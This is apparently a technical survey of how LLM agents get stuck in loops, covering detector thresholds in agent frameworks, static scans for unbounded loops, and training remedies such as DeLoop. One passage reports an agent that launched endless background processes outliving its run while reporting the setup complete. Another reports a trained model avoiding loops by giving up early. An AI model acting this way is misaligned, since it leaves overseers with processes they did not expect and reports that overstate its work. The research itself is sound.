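When the world and the agent are both deterministic, a run that repeats a joint state of the two will never end. A monitor that can read the full state of both can therefore prove that a run is stuck by detecting a repeat. It needs very little memory if it saves the joint state after moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeps only the latest save, and compares each new state with it. In the five rooms, the agent that always takes the red door is in room 2 after four moves and again after seven, so the monitor detects the loop at the seventh move.

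The monitor usually has only the agent's actions and observations, so it has the same problem with aliasing as the agent. Suppose an agent that knows the way out takes the red door three times and then the blue one. A monitor that can only distinguish bright rooms from dim ones records "bright room, red door, dim room" twice, once in room 1 and once in room 3, even though the agent is on the shortest route and never visits a room twice.

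A monitor could still prove a cycle from observations alone, given an upper bound n on the number of joint states. Among n + 1 identical observations in a row, some joint state must have occurred twice. Every observation between those two occurrences was the same, so the observation will never change. In practice n is far too large for this test to be useful. For example, a program with a 30-bit counter can output "still running" a billion times and then finish.

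A language-model agent's context keeps growing, so the joint state may never recur even when the behaviour does. This means that even a monitor that reads everything can't wait for an exact recurrence. It has to look for behaviour that is more common in stuck runs than in healthy ones, and its designer has to decide how much repetition to tolerate.

### Matching calls and results

The simplest test is exact matching. Chen and colleagues counted loops this way, comparing each pair of call and result with all earlier pairs and ignoring differences in spacing or argument order. The agent that was counting clusters of servers produced the following sequence:

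| Call | Result | Has this pair occurred before? | Identical calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | 3,0 | no | 1 |
| (several turns of other work) | | | |
| The same search | 3,0 | yes | 1 |
| The same search | 3,0 | yes | 2 |
| Later: mark row 3, column 0 as visited | | no | 1 |

Exact matching finds two repeats here, but a rule that requires three identical calls in a row finds none because other work separates the first search from the second.

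Some detectors count repeated calls even when other calls come between them. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each call to a short fingerprint and looks for three matches among the last 20 calls. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, keeps a separate count for each tool. The count resets when the tool's inputs change, but not when the agent calls other tools. Either detector could catch the repeated search, depending on what the agent did between searches.

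### Current thresholds

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* is on by default and compares both actions and results. *Tool-loop detection* in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal assistants, compares only tool calls. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, an add-on for Python agents, runs three tests at once.

| Detector | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | the same action and result 4 times, the same action failing 3 times, 3 messages in a row without progress, or two pairs alternating for 6 cycles | the harness can halt the run |
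| OpenClaw | the same call 3 times in a row | the call runs, and the model gets a note telling it to change approach |
| OpenClaw | the same call 20 times in a row | the call does not run and the turn ends |
| OpenRouter (off by default) | a streak of 2, 3 or 6 | the detector reports the repeat at 2, blocks the call at 3 and stops the run at 6 |
| Vstorm | the same call 3 times in a row, two calls alternating twice, or the same result from one tool 3 times | the model gets a warning, or the run aborts if the developer prefers |
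| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | the same call 3 times in the last 20 | the harness warns the model and skips the call, then asks the user if the call recurs |

The documentation gives no measurements to support these numbers, but the repeat probabilities from the CodeGym experiment give a rough idea of what they mean. When Qwen3-8B could read the record, it repeated its last call with probability 0.033. At that rate, an agent would follow any given call with two more identical ones about once in 900 times. With the record removed, the probability was 0.488, and two more identical calls would follow about one time in four. A threshold of three therefore separates these two cases well.

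Twenty identical calls in a row is a much stricter test. Even an agent that repeats itself with probability 0.488 at each step would get that far less than once in 800,000 times. An agent needs a probability above 0.96 at every step to have an even chance of reaching the limit. OpenClaw therefore relies on its note at the third call for most agents, since the stop is only for those almost certain to keep repeating themselves.

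A threshold of two identical calls may be too low. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran a pilot study with coding agents on 30 bug fixes. Without any reminders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made two identical calls in a row on three occasions, and each time its next call was different. The researchers raised their trigger from two calls to three, though so few cases are weak evidence for the change.

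Some developers think capable models don't need a detector. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* advised that users could usually leave the main detectors off for flagship models. *Module loop_guard*, the documentation of another coding agent, described Claude Code and Codex as having no loop detection. The CodeGym results don't settle whether capable models need a detector. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped there, but a single repeat was enough to count, and many of those runs might never have reached a threshold of four.

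### Patterns longer than one call

An agent can also alternate between two calls. In Vstorm's example, it searches the code for "TODO", reads a file, then repeats both calls in the same order. Each call differs from the one before, so a counter of consecutive repeats stays at one. A detector for alternation compares each call with the one two steps back.

This test misses an agent that reads three files in rotation. A more general test compares the last p calls with the p calls before them, for every p up to some limit. Counting repeated calls within a window also works if the window covers several rotations.

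Exact patterns are rare in real coding work, where an agent may do nearly the same thing many times. In a pilot study, Yang, Liu and Sun compared methods of detecting this near-repetition. One method looked for recurring sequences of tool names. It found only three loops in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 30 unassisted runs, and tool names alone could not show whether a round of editing and testing was useful. Another method used numbers to describe each step, including the length of the model's reasoning, the tool and arguments it used, and whether an error occurred, then searched for similar stretches of the run. It flagged 36 loops in the same runs.

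More detections are not necessarily better. The researchers checked two runs of one task by hand, one with reminders and one without, and judged eight of the eleven flagged points to be reasonable places to intervene.

### Tests for lack of progress

A detector can check whether anything changes, rather than whether the agent repeats itself. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, flags a run when the screen stays the same. If an agent clicks in ten different places and nothing on the screen changes, the clicks probably have no effect.

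Vstorm's third test compares the tool and its result but not the arguments. It can catch an agent that keeps rewording a search and getting "no matches", which exact matching of calls would miss. But it would also flag three successful edits to different files if the editing tool returned "done" each time.

A language model can judge less mechanically whether an agent is stuck. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI first checks for identical calls, then in long runs has a model read the recent turns and decide whether the agent is looping. The model's check wrongly flagged batch work such as adding a header to many files. According to *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026), one reason was that the model never received the user's request, so it couldn't tell that the user wanted the repetition. The model also wasn't instructed to compare arguments, so edits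 to different files looked alike.

The change added the request and rewrote the instructions. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. A healthy run can therefore go longer before it is checked, but a stuck one can waste more turns.

### Falling variety before a loop

All of these tests work only after the agent has repeated itself. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for earlier signs in agents that work through a command line. They calculated the entropy of each action from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. In runs that ended in a loop, the entropy drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

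One monitor uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropy of recent actions with values from runs without loops. The test ranks both sets of values together and measures how far the recent ones cluster at one end. For example, if five recent values are all lower than five from runs without loops, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 252, because the ten ranks can be split between the two groups in 252 equally likely ways.

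The true rate of false alarms may be quite different, because the test assumes independent values and successive actions in a run tend to resemble each other. A monitor also repeats the test throughout the run. Even if 100 such tests were independent of one another, about a third of healthy runs would have at least one false alarm. An agent that has found the right approach to a batch of similar files may also become very predictable. The entropy warning is therefore better suited to triggering a mild response than to ending a run.

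### False alarms and missed loops

Polling is the clearest case of useful repetition that a detector may flag. OpenClaw exempts tools that wait for something or check on a running process, and developers can mark their own tools as repeatable. OpenRouter counts a repeat only if the model has seen the earlier result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. However, a detector that exempts polling also misses an agent that polls a dead process forever.

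Retries are harder to exempt because they can involve any tool. In the pilot study by Yang, Liu and Sun, a coding agent without reminders found that the testing program pytest was missing and installed it. When the agent received reminders, they interrupted this sensible recovery. It first tried to write alternative code and returned to installing pytest only after further failures. Coding agents also deliberately make programs fail to reproduce bugs, so a failed call isn't always a mistake.

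Loops escape detection when an irrelevant detail changes between repetitions. Searches for "login error" and "error at login" count as different calls, as do two calls that differ only in their timestamps. OpenRouter lets developers choose which fields to compare, so they can exclude timestamps, but this doesn't catch reworded searches. OpenHands includes the reasoning the model wrote before acting in its comparison, so it may also miss an agent that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently.

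The detector must also decide how closely to compare results. If it ignores them, it can mistake twenty identical calls that each return a new page of search results for a loop. If it compares them exactly, a changing time or process number in the output can hide a loop. OpenClaw's earlier detector removed details such as running times and message numbers, then blocked repeated calls only if their results also matched. It also had separate tests for polling and alternation. The current detector doesn't compare results or run these tests, so it is simpler but relies more on the list of exempt tools.

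### Hard limits

A limit on turns, time or money ends any run that reaches it, but as AutoControl's documentation points out, it can't distinguish a productive run from a stuck one. With a limit of 200 turns, an agent that gets stuck at turn 10 wastes the remaining 190, and an agent making good progress on a task that needs 250 turns can't finish.

Developers set these limits very differently. *loop_guard.rs*, a source file from another coding agent, sets a default limit of 200 iterations for the main agent but no default limit for the helper agents it starts. Gemini CLI lets users cap the number of turns in a session but sets no cap by default.

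Even when a framework offers a limit, developers may leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched agents' source code for this mistake, which they call an infinite agentic loop. In such a loop, the program can keep returning to a model, a tool or another agent with no effective limit on how often. One project asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever the answer is malformed, with no limit on the number of retries.

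Their program, IAL-SCAN, works on Python code written with any of eight common agent frameworks:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored messages and limits.
2. It joins these into a graph, including connections that exist only through the framework, such as the return from a tool to the model.
3. It finds the parts of the graph where execution can come back to the same point. It keeps those that an agent can actually enter and that involve costly calls or a growing history.
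4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A cap on an inner agent's turns does not count if an outer loop can restart that agent, and neither does an exit that depends on the model deciding to stop.
5. GPT-5.5 removes candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

The code analysis found 340 candidate faults in 6,549 repositories. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Precision was 91.9%, but would have been 20% without GPT-5.5. The six false positives all had limits that the program missed, for example because they were set outside the loop. The most common confirmed faults were unlimited retries (17 cases) and unlimited rounds of tool calls (16 cases).

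The reviewers identified these failures by reading code, so they are failures the code permits, not ones observed in runs. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the scan also misses some cases. Hou and colleagues confirmed seven more among alerts from two other methods, and how many all three missed is unknown. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two repeat runs.

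Before anyone runs the agent, a scan of this kind can ensure that every path has a limit. It can't prevent the agent from wasting all the turns it is allowed, and it doesn't check for tasks that make no progress.

### Costs outside the agent's own run

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe cases that most of these detectors would miss. They ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks on their own virtual machines, with email and the chat service Discord. When they told two agents to answer each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time, the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a modest rate, fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, but nothing in the instructions would have ended the conversation.

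The agents went on to design a protocol for working together and didn't repeat themselves word for word, so neither exact matching nor a simple test for new content would have flagged the conversation. Deciding that it should stop required knowing its purpose.

In another case, the researchers asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and monitor whether it went stale. The agent started two background programs, both endless loops, reported that the setup was complete, and ended its run normally. A detector that checks only tool calls would miss these loops, and a limit on the agent's turns would not stop them. The programs need their own time limits, or a harness that shuts them down when the run ends.

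One monitoring task ended differently. An agent asked to check for changed files until nothing was changing checked less and less often for about three minutes, then stopped. Of the three requests, only this one had an end condition.

People also misjudge loops. Before these tests, an owner had shut down an agent that seemed to be caught in an endless exchange with another agent, but a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to continue.

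### What to do after detection

Stopping the run is the only response sure to save its remaining cost, but gives up any chance of finishing. Asking a person whether to continue avoids some false alarms if somebody is there to answer. In an unattended run, the agent either waits indefinitely or, if the harness approves every request automatically, continues as before. Earlier documentation for OpenCode, another coding agent, listed asking as the default response to three identical calls. The *Permissions* page no longer lists this check among the current permissions.

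*RADAgent* (2026) uses a reminder to stop loops in an agent that processes genetic sequencing data. An open model running the agent tended to repeat a call after its work was done, so it was given a reminder to write a summary instead. It stopped repeating the call after the reminder in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two it continued until it reached the limit on calls. The model might have stopped by itself in some of the 12. The paper's comparison without reminders can't show how often, because it replaced the model with a script programmed to continue until it got a reminder.

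Yang and colleagues tested reminders on a larger scale, with 1,350 runs across 90 bug fixes and three models. After valid warnings about longer unproductive stretches, the agents made a real change of approach 61.6% to 90.9% of the time, depending on the setting. Short reminders produced the highest overall rate. Yet the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help, since an agent that leaves a loop still has to find a fix that works.

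Too many reminders can be disruptive. *AgentTether* (2026) waits after each correction before it can intervene again. It also averages its scores over recent steps, so one odd but exploratory action does not trigger a correction. It adds each correction to the result of the tool call, so the model reads it just before choosing its next action.

Another response is to have a different model choose the next action. OpenRouter can hand one turn to a stronger model and then return to the cheaper one. The AIME experiment gives some support for this, since the teacher found a key insight far more often than its student when both continued from the same stuck text. Blocking the repeated call prevents it from running again, but the model may keep proposing it.

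The terminal-agent note compared a higher temperature with a restart from a summary, using the fall in entropy as the signal to intervene:

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With raised temperature | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented more loops than summaries did in both models, but Duan and colleagues prefer summaries because they better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Even in the best case, loops still occurred at about 60% of the original rate.

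Summaries helped the terminal agents but made loops more common in CodeGym, where the harness also summarised healthy runs. In the terminal agents, the summary came after the warning and could remove the repetitive text that was drawing the model into a loop. The two studies also counted loops differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

An agent still needs checking after a restart, because it may go straight back to what it was doing. OpenClaw's earlier design had a guard for this. After the harness compressed an overfull context, the guard compared the next three tool calls and ended the run if all three were identical and returned identical results.

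## What design and training make loops rarer?

Developers can prevent loops, instead of interrupting them, by giving the agent better notes or training the model to use its record better.

### Facts and open questions

An agent that searches a codebase or the web can't keep an exact belief state, because there are far too many possible states. Kausik and colleagues propose a rough substitute. They treat such a search as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the material the agent searches, each search has a cost, and a correct final answer earns a reward. Instead of probabilities, the harness keeps a short list of facts the agent has established and questions that are still open. It updates the list after every search:

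1. A separate call to a language model reads the current list and the new result, but not the rest of the history.
2. The model adds new facts, marks the questions that the result answers, and adds any new questions it raises.
3. If the list has grown beyond ten items, another call merges and trims them to six.
4. The harness discards the raw result and puts the list in the agent's next prompt.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent without such a list had to name the mother of the screenwriter of the film *WarGames*. Its second search returned the answer, the actress Jane Greer. By the eighth round, the agent was still discussing the screenwriters but no longer mentioned their mothers, and it gave a wrong final answer. A list of facts could have kept Greer's name available to the agent.

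The list doesn't show how sure the agent should be of each item. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) adds a verbal estimate of uncertainty to each claim, and trains two models together, one that maintains the beliefs and one that acts. *PABU* (2026) trains a single model to do both jobs.

Kausik and colleagues tested their list with GPT-4o-mini in four harnesses, on questions about long conversations, Wikipedia and code. One harness was ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with searches. On multi-step Wikipedia questions, ReAct scored 29.6% with its usual history and 12.2% when it saw only the latest result. With the list in place of the history, it scored 30.1% when the list had a fixed format and 36.8% when it was in ordinary prose. The prose list beat the usual memory in ten of the 12 combinations of harness and question set, by up to 11.4 points. The other two showed small drops that were not statistically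 significant.

The fixed format produced many entries recording that there was no evidence on an open question. In the conversation tests, the format did better than prose on questions that had no answer and worse on those that did.

Memory also makes it safer to end a search that is finding little new. In another test, the harness ended the search when the agent's queries overlapped heavily and returned few new passages for two rounds in a row. The agent then had to answer from what it had found. In one harness, this cut token use on code questions by 39% and raised accuracy by 16.2 points. But when agents had no memory of earlier results, stopping early lowered their accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by 2.9 points.

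All of these results come from one small, older model. They cover accuracy and cost, so they don't show how much less often the agents repeated a search.

### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Chen and colleagues did count loops. They compared remedies on CodeGym, using Qwen3-8B with a harness that compressed its history at 4,096 tokens.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
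|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary summaries) | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Retrieval from a store of earlier steps | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| ACON, a compressor with improved guidelines | 46.3% | 29.3% | 14.8 |
| Blocking exact duplicates | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Summaries with explicit action records | 52.0–62.7% | 23.3–25.0% | 14.1–15.5 |
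| Full history, for comparison | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |

No remedy brought the loop rate close to the rate with the full history. Asking the model to reflect on its mistakes made little difference, as did adding a list of past actions to the summary.

The blocker refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate is 46.7% if refused calls count, but 5.7% if only calls that ran count. The agent still proposed an already executed call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model had to write out every refused call, so the blocker saved no tokens. It can also block useful calls, since about 30% of the unblocked agent's repeated calls returned something new.

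Another option is to improve the instructions for writing summaries. Min and colleagues do this with TRACE, a method that scores a summary by what the agent does next. From the same point in a task, the agent continues several times with its original history and several times with the summary. The score is the average number of failed or repeated actions with the history, minus the average with the summary. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.9, the summary scores −0.4.

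A language model is then told which of two summaries scored higher, but not what the agent did, and rewrites the instructions accordingly. In AppWorld, agents using the new instructions got better results than agents using existing compression methods, and took about as many steps as agents given the full history. The instructions also worked unchanged for a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code.

### Training an agent on its own loops

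Chen and colleagues' own remedy, DeLoop, changes the model. It uses the agent's past runs to create examples of what to avoid and what to do instead:

1. Run the agent on training tasks with compression switched on.
2. Find each call that repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. This is the rejected action.
3. Find the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat of this kind nor the same call. This is the preferred action. If there is none, discard the example.
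4. Pair the two actions with the history just before the rejected one.
5. Train the model to favour the preferred action when it reads that history.

One such pair comes from the agent that was counting clusters of servers. The prompt is the history before the agent repeated a search, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is marking the server as visited, which the agent did later in the run. In another pair, the preferred action is submitting a final answer.

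The method doesn't need to know whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, it reduces the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- x is the history before the repeated call.
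- y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to action y after history x.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives to the same action. It stays fixed.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Here it is 0.05.

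At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log ½, or 0.69. Suppose the original model repeats the search with probability 0.4 and marks the server with probability 0.1, and training changes these to 0.04 and 0.2. The ratio is then 2 for marking and 0.1 for searching. The bracket equals log 2 − log 0.1, or about 3.0, and multiplying by β gives 0.15, which lowers the loss to 0.62. Because β is small, even this large change in the probabilities reduces the loss only slightly, so training keeps widening the gap between the two ratios.

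The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred action becomes no more likely. In the training logs for Qwen3-8B, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the rejected action fell much further, from −40.6 to −132.6, so training mostly taught the model what to avoid.

The preferred actions still matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with random actions from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%, compared with 5.7% for the original pairs in the same analysis. Training the model to imitate the preferred actions without showing it the rejected ones left the loop rate at 37.7%.

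### What the training achieved

The table shows results on CodeGym with compressed histories, before and after each model trained on pairs from its own runs.

| Model | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
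| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The two models with the lowest success rates before training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, stopped looping almost entirely but solved few additional tasks. The other three still looped in 12% to 26% of runs, yet their success rates rose by six to seven points.

Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to repeat itself, but this explains only part of the drop in loop rates. Among Qwen3-8B runs that lasted 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate still fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, though this drop was much smaller than the one across all runs.

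Success hardly changed after training, and a test at 250 points where the untrained model had looped helps explain why. At these points, Qwen3-8B chose the looping action 6.0% of the time after training, down from 15.6%. It chose the action that had originally ended the loop about as often as before, but it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. So the model often learned to submit an answer rather than find a better next step.

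Finishing early did not lower the success rate on the tasks where it was most common. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, the same share as the untrained model, which took 13 steps on average.

### How well the training transfers

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a larger set, adding 4,635 pairs from household games and command-line tasks. They tested this version, DeLoop-Mix, in other environments:

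| Environment | Loop rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household games | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld experiments | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

The test games in the first two environments were new to the model, but some of its training pairs came from similar games. It had no training pairs from AppWorld or ScienceWorld, and its success rate fell in both. The untrained model solved so few tasks there that these drops are weak evidence that the training did harm. But the trained model still looped in most ScienceWorld runs, so it had not learned a general habit of checking its record.

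The results were better in web research, where the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% and accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-32B, trained only on CodeGym pairs, also improved in ALFWorld. Its loop rate fell only from 64.9% to 54.5%, but its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

### Penalties and rewards

Reinforcement learning can penalise repetition directly. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt, gives each a reward, and makes the better ones more likely. Each response gets a score called an advantage:

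A = (R − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model proposes four actions and one of them repeats an earlier call. If the repeat gets a reward of −1 and the others get 0, the repeat has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others has +0.58. The model becomes less likely to repeat the call, but it doesn't learn which of the other three actions is best, because they all have the same advantage.

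Penalizing each looping action reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0%, with a success rate of 24.7%. A single reward for the whole run left the loop rate at 47.3%, probably because it didn't identify which actions were repeats. Rewarding the model for choosing a known correct action hardly helped either. In 97.3% of the groups, every response got the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model had nothing to learn from.

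In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward exploration instead. They found that agents trained only to complete tasks explored little and kept returning to familiar states. Their training alternates between ordinary tasks and runs where the agent only explores. In those runs, the agent is rewarded for the share of predefined checkpoints, such as places and useful objects, that it discovers. Agents trained this way explored more broadly and did better on tasks than agents trained on tasks alone. Someone has to draw up the checkpoints for each training environment, whereas DeLoop needs only a record of calls and results.

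### Exploration errors and exploitation errors

An agent can waste time without repeating a call, and it sometimes has to retrace its steps. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that accounts for both. An agent moves around a grid and sees only its current cell and the available moves. Some cells contain tasks with meaningless names such as D7UX. A task may require the agent to complete others first, so the agent may have to return to a task it found too early.

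Exploring means looking for something new, and exploiting means using what the agent already knows. Which one the agent should do depends on the situation:

| Situation | Where the agent should go | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | an unvisited cell | an exploration error |
| The final task is ready | the final task | an exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | a ready task | an exploitation error |
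| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | either | both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any suitable destination. This rule isn't enough when there are several destinations, because an agent going back and forth between two of them is always approaching one. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which starts again from zero whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a ready task:

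S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate closed loops in the agent's path. The agent may use each connection between cells twice and visit each cell twice without penalty. Beyond that, e counts further uses of connections and n counts further visits to cells. When there are several destinations, a move that increases S is an error.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored, then goes up, back to the middle, down, and back to the middle. The last move brings it to the middle cell for the third time, which raises n to 1 and counts as the first error. Looking into a side branch once and coming back would not count as an error.

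Counting repeated calls can't distinguish progress from error. An agent may repeat earlier moves with identical results while walking along a familiar corridor to a task that has just become ready, but it is making progress. If it turns away from the final task when that task is ready, it makes an error immediately, even if it has never made that move before.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models. In a linear fit, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in their success rates, compared with 0.6% for the exploitation error. Part of this relationship follows from the test's design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. The result might be different for work where all the information is available from the start.

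Exploration also improved without any training. Adding one sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. In a separate test, an ordinary program gave the model an up-to-date list of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and ready tasks. Its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, even though all of this information was already in its history. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 51.9% to 88.9%. Each of these figures comes from only 27 runs, but the differences are large.

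Other studies have found failures that exact matching would miss. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point of an unknown function often found an early peak and spent most of their remaining tries on different points near it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of web agents, starting from a state they shared. Some agents committed to an answer before they had enough evidence, while others kept browsing when they should have finished.

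Agents can repeat an action too rarely as well as too often. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three models used most of them to re-test candidates. Another relied too much on single readings, which could be high by luck. Giving the first three a list of untried candidates made them re-test less, and two of them then made much better final choices on real protein data.

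### What to record

The experiments that removed one call from an agent's record showed that the agent needs to know what it did and what result it got. The grid and laboratory studies suggest that it should also have a list of what it hasn't tried. With only a ledger of past actions, the agent can see what to avoid but has to think of an alternative itself, which may be why those lists worked and CodeGym's ledger did not. The studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

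Ordinary software should keep these lists where possible, because it can copy calls and results exactly. An agent that searches text usually needs a language model to pick out the facts and open questions, and prose seems to suit them better than a rigid format.

A model may also have to learn to use its notes, just as the cart's one bit was useless until the cart learned to act on it. With the action ledger, DeLoop-Mix lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 62.7% to 11.3% and raised its success rate from 23.3% to 29.0%.

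### Where to use randomness

Random choice works best where mistakes do little harm and can be undone, so it is a reasonable way to pick which unread file to open next but a poor way to decide whether to delete a file or send a payment. Raising the temperature adds randomness to both kinds of decision, because it affects everything the model writes, including the arguments of its tool calls. A harness could instead wait until the agent is stuck and then choose at random from the untried options. Kausik and colleagues suggest something similar, switching to a new hypothesis that still fits the evidence when a search stalls, but they have not tested it.

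### Why fewer loops may not mean more success

An agent can avoid loops by ending tasks early. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a higher learning rate, so that each update changed the model more, its loop rate fell to 0.7%. But it took only 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%, below the untrained model's 25.1%.

Success can also improve while looping stays almost the same. When trained only on pairs from outside CodeGym, the model still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, but its success rate rose to 31.3%, higher than with any of the training mixtures that greatly reduced loops.

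A developer who compared these two versions by loop rate alone would pick the one that gives up. The comparison also has to include success, steps per task and, if a blocker stops repeated actions from running, the number of repeats the model proposes.
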